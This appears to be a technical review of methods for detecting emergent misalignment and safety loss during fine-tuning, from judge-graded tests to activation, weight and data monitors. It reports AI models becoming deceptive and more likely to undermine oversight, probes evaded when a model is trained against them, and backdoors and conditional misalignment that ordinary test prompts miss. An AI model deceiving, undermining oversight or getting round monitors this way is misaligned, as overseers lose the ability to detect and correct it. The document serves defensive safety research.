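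The timing depends heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoint was never later than step 4. By then the models had made, on average, only 38.6% of their eventual progress on the training loss, and one model had no safe checkpoint at all. In most cases, reloading the last safe checkpoint would have returned a half-trained model. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, because advice that endangers patients is close to the test's questions about harm.

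Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell in models trained with LoRA on several narrow datasets. For one model trained on risky financial advice, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower loss. Longer training can undo a defence. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraints on a model's internal features worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued.

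All these runs used data chosen to cause damage, and the resulting models may be unusual. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned models of this type often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, while frontier models rarely do. The 93% figure may therefore not apply to an ordinary customer's run.

Stopping early can be a mistake when the data is harmless. In *Safety Measurements*, models generally became more harmful during the first one or two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and then improved. Both eight-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they started. An alarm in the first epoch would have been correct, but the provider might have done better to finish the run and test again.

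### Hallucination as an early sign

An earlier sign of trouble would give a slow alarm more time. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for one in *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematics data, each in a normal, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version. They tested a checkpoint every two steps, which gave 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice, which they call the "evil" trait.

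With the bad medical data, hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps) before malice. At 50 prompts per checkpoint, this would allow 900 to 1,100 prompts, several times the 174 needed to detect a jump from 5% to 15% in the running example. However, the lead depends on what counts as the start. Park and colleagues also report that hallucination spiked from step 2 and that malice began at steps 14 to 16, a lead of only six or seven checkpoints. By step 20, malice had already reached 31 on the mildly bad data and 47 on the strongly bad data.

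In the mathematics runs, by contrast, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice stayed below 0.75 throughout. A provider that treated hallucination as a warning of malice would have stopped these runs on a false alarm.

One model can't establish a general rule, and the medical lead comes from only two damaging runs. The order may also simply reflect that bad medical advice is largely false, so a model that begins to imitate it makes false statements straight away. If so, the hallucination score measures how well the model has learned the bad data, and it may be of little use in a run where the data are accurate but malicious.

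Schreiber and Goldstein often found the opposite order. They tracked truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness and alignment both deteriorated in five runs on insecure code. Alignment deteriorated first in three of them, truthfulness in one, and both at the same time in one. In the seven models trained on medical advice where both deteriorated, truthfulness never did so first. Repeating common falsehoods is different from inventing facts, so these results don't directly contradict Park and colleagues, but they weaken the case for a fixed order.

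Hallucination also rises in harmless runs. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% in the first epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed high. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that training on new facts also increases hallucination on other tasks. Many customers fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, so their runs could trigger a hallucination alarm without any loss of safety.

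The choice of baseline affects how often an alarm sounds. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the original model's accuracy. An alarm that measures the drop from the peak would therefore be much more likely to sound than one that measures it from the original model's accuracy.

A provider can still use hallucination to decide when to test more for harmful compliance. Suppose it normally tests each checkpoint on 50 harmful prompts, and increases this to 200 when hallucination rises. The bets on harmful compliance remain fair because the provider uses earlier results to choose the number of prompts, before the model answers any of them. With one new bet per checkpoint, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm chance also stays the same. If hallucination is a poor predictor, the provider has run some unnecessary prompts but hasn't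 interrupted a harmless job.

### What an average hides

A model can have a good average score and still fail badly on a minority of prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab prove this with a simple construction. Let Z be the degradation on a random safety prompt, μ the largest average that the provider allows, and τ the level it considers unacceptable. For any share α with ατ < μ, there is a Z that satisfies

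E[Z] ≤ μ and P(Z > τ) ≥ α.

It is enough for degradation to be slightly above τ on a share α of the prompts and zero on the rest. For example, a provider might limit the average degradation to 0.1. If safe answers become 11 times less probable on 4% of prompts and don't change on the others, the average is 0.04 × log 11, or just under 0.1. In practice, degradation on some prompts can be even worse without exceeding the limit, because improvements on others offset it in the average.

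Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of prompts with severe degradation:

P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

They call this a chance constraint and use α = 5% and τ = 0.1 in their main experiments. To apply it to the running example, the provider draws a stored answer at random and sets X = 1 if its degradation exceeds τ and X = 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that the average of X is at most 5%, so the earlier e-detectors work unchanged. The detectors would not work directly on Δ, because it has no upper limit.

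In one experiment, they trained Qwen 3.5 4B on safe answers, then on film reviews with 5% harmful examples mixed in. A classifier flagged 42.5% of the final model's answers to harmful prompts, about the same as the original model's 43.0%. But the 90th percentile of the classifier's estimated probability of harm had risen from 0.71 to 0.81, so the worst answers had become worse. The result depends on which model is the baseline. The safety training had first reduced the flagged share to 35.0%, so an alarm that used that intermediate model as its baseline could have detected a rise in both measures.

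The prompts with severe failures may also tend to resemble the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein used the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment to compare GPT-4o trained on insecure code with the copy trained on secure code. The gap in alignment scores was 32 points for "What is your wish?" but 2 points for a question about a troublesome husband. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that prompts closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal representations, drew more misaligned answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A provider could therefore add test prompts that resemble each customer's data.

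The provider could also bet on each topic separately. Suppose the prompts cover ten topics equally, and fine-tuning raises the compliance rate from 5% to 65% on one of them. The overall rate rises only to 11%. With a threshold of 200,000, the bet designed for 15% would take about 560 prompts to detect this rise. Separate bets for each topic, updated only when a prompt on that topic comes up, would take about 180. The threshold can stay the same because the provider still stakes one dollar per prompt across all topics. However, the null hypothesis is stricter, because it requires the compliance rate to stay within 5% on every topic.

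Test topics can't reveal misalignment that appears only under a condition nobody thinks to test. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

### When the judge is wrong

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers in ways that cause an automatic judge to misclassify them. *Safety Measurements* trained Qwen models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the resulting models also replied to harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so an alarm using it would have mistaken the loss of fluency for a loss of safety. The apparent harmfulness rate rose from 27.0%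 before training to 48.7% for the most accurate four-billion-parameter model, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the eight-billion-parameter version.

Incoherent answers can outnumber the misaligned ones that a provider is looking for. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, earlier small models with emergent misalignment gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and coherent answers only 69% of the time. Newer models of this kind give misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, which makes them easier to grade.

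*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) checks its main conclusions with a second judge and applies a coherence requirement to harmful answers too. Under this requirement, a model that produced only gibberish would look perfectly safe, so the provider should track coherence as a separate statistic.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, different prompts or evaluators can lead to opposite conclusions about its safety. In *Safety Measurements*, Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics ended up well below its original harmfulness rate on one set of prompts and above it on another. One evaluator rated a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca as less harmful after the fifth epoch than after the first, while another found that it complied more often. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges grade the same 100 completions from 0 to 10, and the judges'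 scores differed by 2.3 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94% of the completions identically across three attempts. Such consistency makes a single judge suitable for tracking changes, but it also means that grading more answers will not average out the judge's errors.

The effect on an alarm is easy to calculate. Let θ be the true compliance rate, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of safe answers it marks as harmful), and s the share of harmful answers that it catches. Adapting a formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the apparent rate is

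f + (s − f)θ.

The table applies this to the running example, with a threshold of 200,000. It assumes the provider knows the judge's error rates and adjusts both the limit and the bet to match. The first three judges catch every harmful answer. The error rates in the last row come from *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio. Human graders checked 500 decisions by the study's judge and found that the judge had flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones.

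| Judge | Apparent rate at a true 5% | Apparent rate at a true 15% | Prompts to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5.0% | 15.0% | 174 |
| 5% false positives | 9.8% | 19.3% | 297 |
| 10% false positives | 14.5% | 23.5% | 430 |
| 13.7% false positives, 1.6% missed | 17.9% | 26.4% | 556 |

False positives raise the apparent rate of harmful answers more before the damage than after it, which narrows the gap between the two rates. They also add harmful-looking answers that carry no information about the change. With the judge from *SARSteer*, detection takes about 11 checkpoints instead of three and a half.

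Ignoring the judge's errors and keeping the 5% limit is worse. Suppose a safe model complies with 2% of harmful prompts and the judge has a 10% false-positive rate. The apparent compliance rate is then 11.8%, and the bet designed for 15% would typically raise a false alarm after about 390 prompts. Nearly every safe run would end in a false alarm, despite the nominal 1% guarantee.

Lee and colleagues show how to recover the true rate by solving the formula for θ, using error rates estimated from answers that humans have also graded. This corrects the bias but doesn't shorten the delay, and the human grading is expensive. One of their examples, with a judge that makes many errors, needs about 200 human-graded answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, and 10 points is the size of the whole rise from 5% to 15%.

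The judge's error rates may also change during the run, and a correction based on the original model's answers would miss this. If the judge catches every harmful answer, a rise in its false-positive rate from 5% to 15% raises the apparent compliance rate exactly as much as the same rise in true compliance. Fresh human grades, as in prediction-powered monitoring, can distinguish the two.

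## Activations, weights and training loss as warning signals

Generating and grading answers takes a lot of computation, and the judge can be wrong. A provider that runs the training can also read the activations, the weights and the training loss. None of these requires the model to generate answers, and the training program normally records the loss anyway. But all three change in every run, so the provider has to work out which changes are associated with harm.

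### Seven directions in the activations

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It predicts a checkpoint's emergent-misalignment rate without having the model generate any answers. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations at every layer for each token of a prompt. Earlier research found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. Pushing the activations along such a direction can, for example, make a model's answers more honest or more flattering.

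The monitor works in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, five instructions tell the model to show it and five tell it to do the opposite. Combining each instruction with the same 30 questions gives 150 sets of activations per side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.
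2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model, such as a request to explain how a neural network learns. Average the activations at the last token of each prompt, and measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions.
3. Feed the seven distances to a regressor that predicts the misalignment rate, and flag the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

In symbols, the drift along trait j at checkpoint k is

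xⱼ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dⱼ / ‖h̄₀‖,

where dⱼ is the direction, h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k, and h̄₀ is the average for the original model. Dividing by the length of h̄₀ makes models with large and small activations comparable. The seven values together form the drift vector.

The regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To train it, Nghiem and colleagues carried out 12 LoRA runs on each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The runs used insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful compliance. The researchers saved 13 checkpoints per run and had each one answer 72 open-ended questions. GPT-4o graded the resulting 11,232 answers per model for alignment and coherence. Once the regressor is trained, monitoring a new checkpoint requires only the 115 neutral prompts.

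They tested the monitor on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. This gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met that definition. The table compares the seven traits with other quantities that a regressor could use.

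| What the regressor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along one combined axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the activation change, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The seven-trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. Training loss did poorly. It measures how closely the model matches its training examples, so it can fall in the same way whether the model is learning good advice or bad. The choice of traits also matters. When Nghiem and colleagues used seven concepts unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

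The combined axis in the table is the direction along which the drift vectors varied most. It accounts for 78.6% of their variation, and movement along it mainly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Distance along this axis alone is not a reliable measure of misalignment. Two Llama runs ended up equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2%. Only the full set of seven traits distinguished the two runs.

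### Is it harm or just change?

A monitor that responds to any large change would be useless to a provider whose customers all want large changes. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this problem with a fourth dataset, in which people describe reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious reply to each prompt, which produced a second version that differed only in its replies, and then fine-tuned every model on both versions.

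Misalignment reached 7.4% to 26.4% in the models trained on reckless replies and stayed below 0.5% in those given harmless training. The harmless runs still produced drift 72% as large as the dangerous runs in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. The monitor predicted much lower misalignment rates for the harmless runs, all of which ended below the 6% threshold. It missed 6.2% of all dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of all safe ones. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the data as well as the amount of training.

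The misses were all borderline, with measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, and some may be measurement errors rather than real misses. With 72 answers, a model with a true misalignment rate of 8% will score below 6% about 31% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor needs calibration data containing similar harm. In the main test, both datasets that caused misalignment consisted of bad advice, as did one of the calibration datasets. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all bad advice from calibration but kept the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they removed the extreme-sports data as well, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint for three of the four models.

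The failure was inevitable for two of those models, Qwen and Gemma, because no checkpoint left in their calibration data had a misalignment rate above 6%. A random forest predicts by averaging the rates in its calibration data, so its prediction could not exceed 6%, whatever the activations were. A monitor of this type would therefore never sound an alarm if a provider calibrated it only on harmless runs.

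### When the monitor sounds

The monitor, which tracks a signal inside the model, usually didn't fire before bad answers appeared. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, it fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The mean lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

Three of the four early alarms came in Llama runs on financial advice, one checkpoint (ten steps) ahead. The late alarms were all one checkpoint behind, which matters little if the provider keeps every checkpoint. The monitor eventually flagged all 24 dangerous runs. It is useful because it is about as prompt as a 72-question test but needs no generated answers.

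All five false positives occurred in runs that later became dangerous. They count as errors when each checkpoint is scored separately, but a provider would probably find the warning useful.

### Error rates per checkpoint are not rates per run

A customer cares whether the provider will stop a harmless job, and at a 2.0% false-positive rate per checkpoint, the chance of that depends on how the false positives are spread across runs. If that rate applies to harmless runs with 13 checkpoints each, the share of runs with at least one false positive can range from 2%, when the false positives fill whole runs, to 26%, when no run has more than one. If errors are independent, the share is 23%, or 55% for runs with 40 checkpoints.

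None of the 12 held-out runs that stayed safe had a false alarm. That is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the 12 runs are three runs of each of four models, all on a single task, the number sequences.

More checkpoints would not solve the problem. When a provider tests a model's answers, much of the uncertainty comes from random sampling, and more prompts reduce it. The monitor uses the same 115 prompts every time, and an unchanged model gives almost the same activations. The main risk is that the regressor is wrong about this customer's task, in which case it will probably be wrong at checkpoint after checkpoint. A CUSUM on its predictions would add up the same mistake repeatedly, making it look like growing evidence.

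A threshold based on reference runs would give a per-run guarantee, but with 12 runs the guaranteed false-alarm chance can't go below 1/13, or 7.7%. It is more practical to use the monitor, like the hallucination score, to set how many answers to test. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it this way, as a screen that takes little compute and triggers a proper evaluation.

For example, suppose the provider grades 50 answers per checkpoint, and the share of bad ones jumps from 5% to 15%. An e-detector with one new bet per checkpoint and a threshold of 4,000 has only about a 6% chance of raising an alarm at the first bad checkpoint. If the monitor flags that checkpoint and the provider grades 200 answers, the chance is about 80%. The 1% limit on false alarms holds no matter how unreliable the monitor is. The provider must still grade some answers at unflagged checkpoints, or harm that the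 monitor misses will go undetected.

### Changing the model or the training method

The next table shows what happened when Nghiem and colleagues used the monitor outside the conditions of its calibration.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
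| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning, calibrated on LoRA runs of the same models | 21.7% | 0% |
| Models already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

Even the larger Qwen model, from the same family as one of the four original models, needed its own calibration. The monitor also underestimated the misalignment rate under full fine-tuning, where drift levels off within ten steps instead of building up over about 60 as it does with LoRA. Lowering the alarm threshold after the results were known cut the misses to 8.9%.

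The failure on models that start out misaligned probably follows from the formula. Drift is zero at the first checkpoint no matter how the starting model behaves, and the regressor has learned to predict little danger when drift is small. Recalibration did not help much. The recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. At 22%, one of its better settings, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A provider should therefore test the starting model's answers before relying on any measure of change.

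Paraphrasing the instructions that define the traits raised misses from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same 6% threshold. The ranking of checkpoints hardly changed, so the monitor mainly needed a new threshold.

Longer harmless runs matter more for a commercial service. In 626-step runs on 5,000 Alpaca examples, an alarm based only on the combined axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. An alarm that used all seven traits and the step number flagged 95% of Llama's checkpoints but none of Mistral's. Nghiem and colleagues got much better results by adding long harmless runs to the calibration and using only the combined axis, the step number and the ratio of the two. This version flagged no Alpaca checkpoints for three models and 2.8% for the fourth, and it missed no dangerous checkpoints in equally long runs on financial advice.

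They counted Alpaca as harmless because misalignment stayed below 6%. But after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the model answered almost half of harmful requests. A monitor trained to predict emergent misalignment could correctly leave such a run unflagged, even though an alarm for harmful compliance should stop it.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a signal that may change before a model's answers do. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. This is a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary, which here had 2.1 million features. They then looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

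To find out which of these mattered, they added each of the top 1,000 to GPT-4o's activations and looked at what the model wrote. The feature with the strongest effect is normally most active on text where morally dubious characters speak, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved their answers. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

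They next varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but 0% of the sampled answers were misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also gave 0% misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

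These comparisons involve finished models, each trained on a different mixture. They do not show that the feature rises before the answers change within a single run, although that is plausible. A score of 0% also does not rule out rare misalignment, since a model that gives misaligned answers 1% of the time has a 5% chance of giving none in 300.

Whether a rise at 5% bad data would be an early warning or a false alarm also depends on what the provider wants to detect. An alarm on that model would be false if the null hypothesis concerns the share of misaligned answers, but useful if the provider also wants to know about poisoned data. The cheating model is a clearer success because it had a real problem that the standard questions missed.

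Nobody has reported how often the toxic persona feature would give false alarms across ordinary customer runs. The rate could be high, since the single "evil" direction that Nghiem and colleagues tested flagged a quarter of the safe checkpoints. Their result may not transfer, because they used smaller models and derived the direction from contrasting prompts instead of a sparse autoencoder.

### Do the directions keep their meaning?

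Every method so far fixes its directions before training and assumes that they still mean the same thing later. A probe is a classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put probes to a severe test by training two models to lower a probe's harmfulness score. One was a Llama 3 8B model with its refusals removed, and the other was a Mistral 7B model with little safety training.

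When the researchers kept the probe fixed, training moved the activations to the safe side of its boundary and drove its penalty to zero, but the models still answered harmful requests. A separate judge's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially.

They then fitted new probes from scratch to the models trained with updated probes. A new probe scored a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for the original models. For dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, the figures were 98% to 99% after training and 99% before. A simple probe could therefore still find the information in the models after training.

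Ordinary fine-tuning does not train a model to evade a probe, so a fixed probe should stay accurate longer than it did here. It can still become less accurate as the activations drift, and a falling score would then look like an improvement. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint reduces this risk but complicates an alarm in two ways.

First, the accuracy of a refitted probe is weak evidence of a model's safety. The original Llama model in this study complied with harmful requests, yet a probe on its activations could distinguish harmful from harmless text 89% of the time. A provider therefore has to generate answers from the model and apply the probe to those. Second, each refit can shift the scale of the scores, which could trigger an alarm even if the model has not changed.

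Prediction-powered monitoring can avoid the second problem. The judge it corrects can be a probe that the provider refits at every checkpoint, as long as the provider refits the probe before drawing the answers for that checkpoint. The provider then does not need a large judge model, but it still has to generate answers and have people grade a few of them.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks finished models without generating text. It runs pairs of similar prompts, such as requests for help building a bomb and building a birdhouse, and measures how many standard deviations separate their activations. Cross-validated thresholds correctly classified ten of the 14 models tested. One version of Llama 3.1 8B had a separation of 5.45, well above the pass mark of 3.5, but complied with 97% of harmful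 requests.

This could happen because Messenger's scanner reads the middle layers, where Guo and colleagues found the refusal signal in their damaged models. The scanner could therefore detect that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, even if the model no longer acts on the distinction.

### Drift in the weights

Measuring changes in the weights requires no prompts. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University in Shenyang asked whether fine-tuning on harmless data moves the weights in a dangerous direction. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on unsafe answers and defined the danger direction V as the difference between the copy's weights and the original's. They built a safety direction in a similar way, using a copy trained to prefer safe answers.

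At each step of a harmless run, they measured how far the weights θₖ had moved along each direction:

p(k) = (θₖ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖.

When Qwen3-8B was trained with LoRA on 5,000 ordinary instructions, its drift along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As the drift rose from 0 to about 6, an automatic safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The model seems to keep most of its safety behaviour up to a certain amount of drift and then lose it quickly.

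The drift appeared in all six combinations of three models and two harmless datasets. The two phases were less consistent, and Llama 3.1 8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. More data produced more drift and a greater loss of safety. Qwen3-8B ended at about 8 on the danger measure with a safety score of 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, and at about 12 with a score of −0.3 after training on 50,000.

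A signal that moves while most of the safety behaviour is still intact is useful for an alarm. However, this signal rises in every run, including those that end with little damage, so an alarm triggered by any increase would sound every time. The provider needs to know how much drift a given model can tolerate, which it would have to learn from earlier runs that it had also tested for safety.

The name "danger direction" may also overstate what it measures. The researchers trained the harmful copy to imitate answers, as in the harmless runs, but trained the safe copy with a preference-based method. Part of the shared movement may therefore come from imitation training in general. However, they confirmed that pushing a model's weights along the danger direction makes the model less safe. Building the direction with a safe copy trained to imitate safe answers would help separate the two explanations.

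The same measurement can rank individual examples. Training on a single example z would change each weight matrix W_m by a small amount ΔW_m(z). The risk score compares that change with the two directions:

S(z) = Σ_m [ΔW_m(z)/‖ΔW_m(z)‖] · (D_m − A_m),

where D_m and A_m are the parts of the danger and safety directions that belong to matrix m, each scaled to length 1. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one. Dividing by the size of the change stops examples with short answers from dominating the ranking.

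To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the examples in harmless datasets, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest risk to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The Qwen3-8B models trained on Dolly instructions complied with 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful requests, from the highest-risk group to the lowest. The rate fell from each group to the next in ten of 12 settings, compared with one of six for the best earlier methods. Scores from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the data correctly for a version four times as large.

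The score ranks examples by risk but doesn't predict the compliance rate they will produce. The second-riskiest group of Alpaca examples produced a compliance rate of 27.3% in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.5% in Llama 2 7B. A provider therefore can't use the score to predict whether a run will cross a 5% limit, but after an alarm could use it to decide which of the examples used since the last safe checkpoint to inspect first.

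### A test with known answers

Change-point alarms on language models are hard to judge because nobody knows exactly when the damage began. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, created a setting where this is known. The paper's encoders are small networks, with 0.7 million parameters, that turn an image into a list of numbers. Kakati trained them on computer-generated images whose content depended on three known factors. At each checkpoint, a simple readout measured how well the encoder's output still revealed those factors.

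In nine of ten standard runs, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned. None of the usual training signals revealed the decline. The training loss kept falling, and eight of the 11 signals that Kakati tracked looked better in the declining runs than in the others. The checkpoint with the lowest loss always came at or after the start of the decline.

Kakati then applied three change detectors to every signal. The CUSUM detector looked for shifts in either direction. EWMA, an exponentially weighted moving average, gives the newest value a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%. Page-Hinkley keeps a running sum and raises an alarm when the sum moves far from its lowest or highest value so far. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline.

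The best pairings caught nine of 26 declines in time, and Kakati identified them after seeing the results of more than 80 pairings. One, which applied EWMA to a part of the training objective, gave false alarms in two of the 13 runs without a decline. Others that caught nine gave false alarms in five to seven of those runs. No detector applied to the training loss caught more than four declines.

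Kakati set each threshold 10% above the highest value seen in four control runs. This gives no guarantee about the false-alarm rate, because the control runs used a different distribution of images. Even if the runs were interchangeable, a threshold at the highest of four values would only limit the chance of a false alarm to one in five.

An accidental result shows that the detectors were not the main problem. Kakati had computed one signal incorrectly, in a way that made it sensitive to one of the three factors. On the faulty signal, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm. On the correct version, the same rules applied to the same runs caught at most one decline. The faulty signal can't be used in practice because computing it requires knowing the factors in advance.

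The figure of nine in 26 does not apply to language models, because these encoders were tiny, were trained from scratch and had no safety behaviour to lose. Their decline was also abrupt, and Kakati could not establish its cause. The encoders still show that a model can lose something it has learned while its loss and most other training signals improve. Training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' runs, which suggests that this can happen in language models too. A provider would therefore gain more from finding a signal that responds to the harm it cares about than from replacing CUSUM with another rule.

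## Poisoned data and adversaries that adapt

Kakati's encoders unintentionally lost something they had learned while most of the monitored signals improved. An attacker who knows roughly what a provider monitors may aim for the same result. The attacker might keep the change in the monitored statistic very small, or cause harm the statistic doesn't capture. Theorists have worked out the effects of small changes in some detail, but harm the statistic doesn't capture is the greater danger.

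### Shuffled data has no change-point

A provider could monitor two streams during a fine-tuning run. The data stream is the sequence of training examples z₁, z₂, z₃, … in the order the program uses them. The model stream is the sequence of scores that successive checkpoints receive on the provider's tests.

Training programs normally shuffle the examples first, which makes them exchangeable. In Alssum and colleagues' poisoned film reviews, 500 of the 5,000 examples were harmful. After shuffling, any stretch of 100 examples contains about ten harmful ones, give or take three, whether it comes early or late in the epoch, so there is no change to detect. A more sophisticated detector would not help. If a test for change gives an alarm on at most 1% of exchangeable sequences, whatever they contain, it also gives an alarm on at most 1% of shuffled poisoned datasets, because those are exchangeable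 too.

The model stream can still change a great deal. An alarm on the compliance rate could have detected the damage that this dataset did.

A provider could bet on the level of poison in the data stream instead of a change, for example against the hypothesis that at most 1% of the examples are harmful. This is unnecessary when the provider has the whole dataset before the first update, because it can count the harmful examples. Sequential monitoring makes more sense when a customer keeps sending new examples, such as a weekly batch of support conversations, because the poison can then begin on a particular date.

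Counting harmful examples also requires each one to look harmful, but examples that pass screening individually can still teach a model something harmful together. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect of their own can create a backdoor when the dataset also contains clean examples.

### Harm that ordinary prompts do not bring out

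A backdoor can also leave the model stream unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small models that answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without a backdoor. When the trigger is present, the backdoored models almost always agree with any wrong answer the user suggests.

Suppose a model complies with a share r of ordinary harmful prompts and a share s of those that contain the trigger. If a fraction q of the test prompts contain it, the monitored compliance rate is

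(1 − q)r + qs.

With r = 2% and s = 100%, the monitored rate exceeds 5% only when q, the share of test prompts containing the trigger, is above about one in 33. A provider that doesn't know the trigger will have q close to zero, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't raise it.

Experiments with ordinary prompting give similar results. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests six open models with eleven kinds of backdoor. Asking the same question repeatedly exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each answer back to the model as its next input exposed backdoors in about 19% of the combinations and in five of the six models. Feeding answers back is useful for an occasional check, but it would be a weak basis for an alarm because it misses about four-fifths of the combinations.

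Harm can be conditional even if nobody plants a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. They then asked the models the standard emergent misalignment questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like the code in the training data.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
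|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

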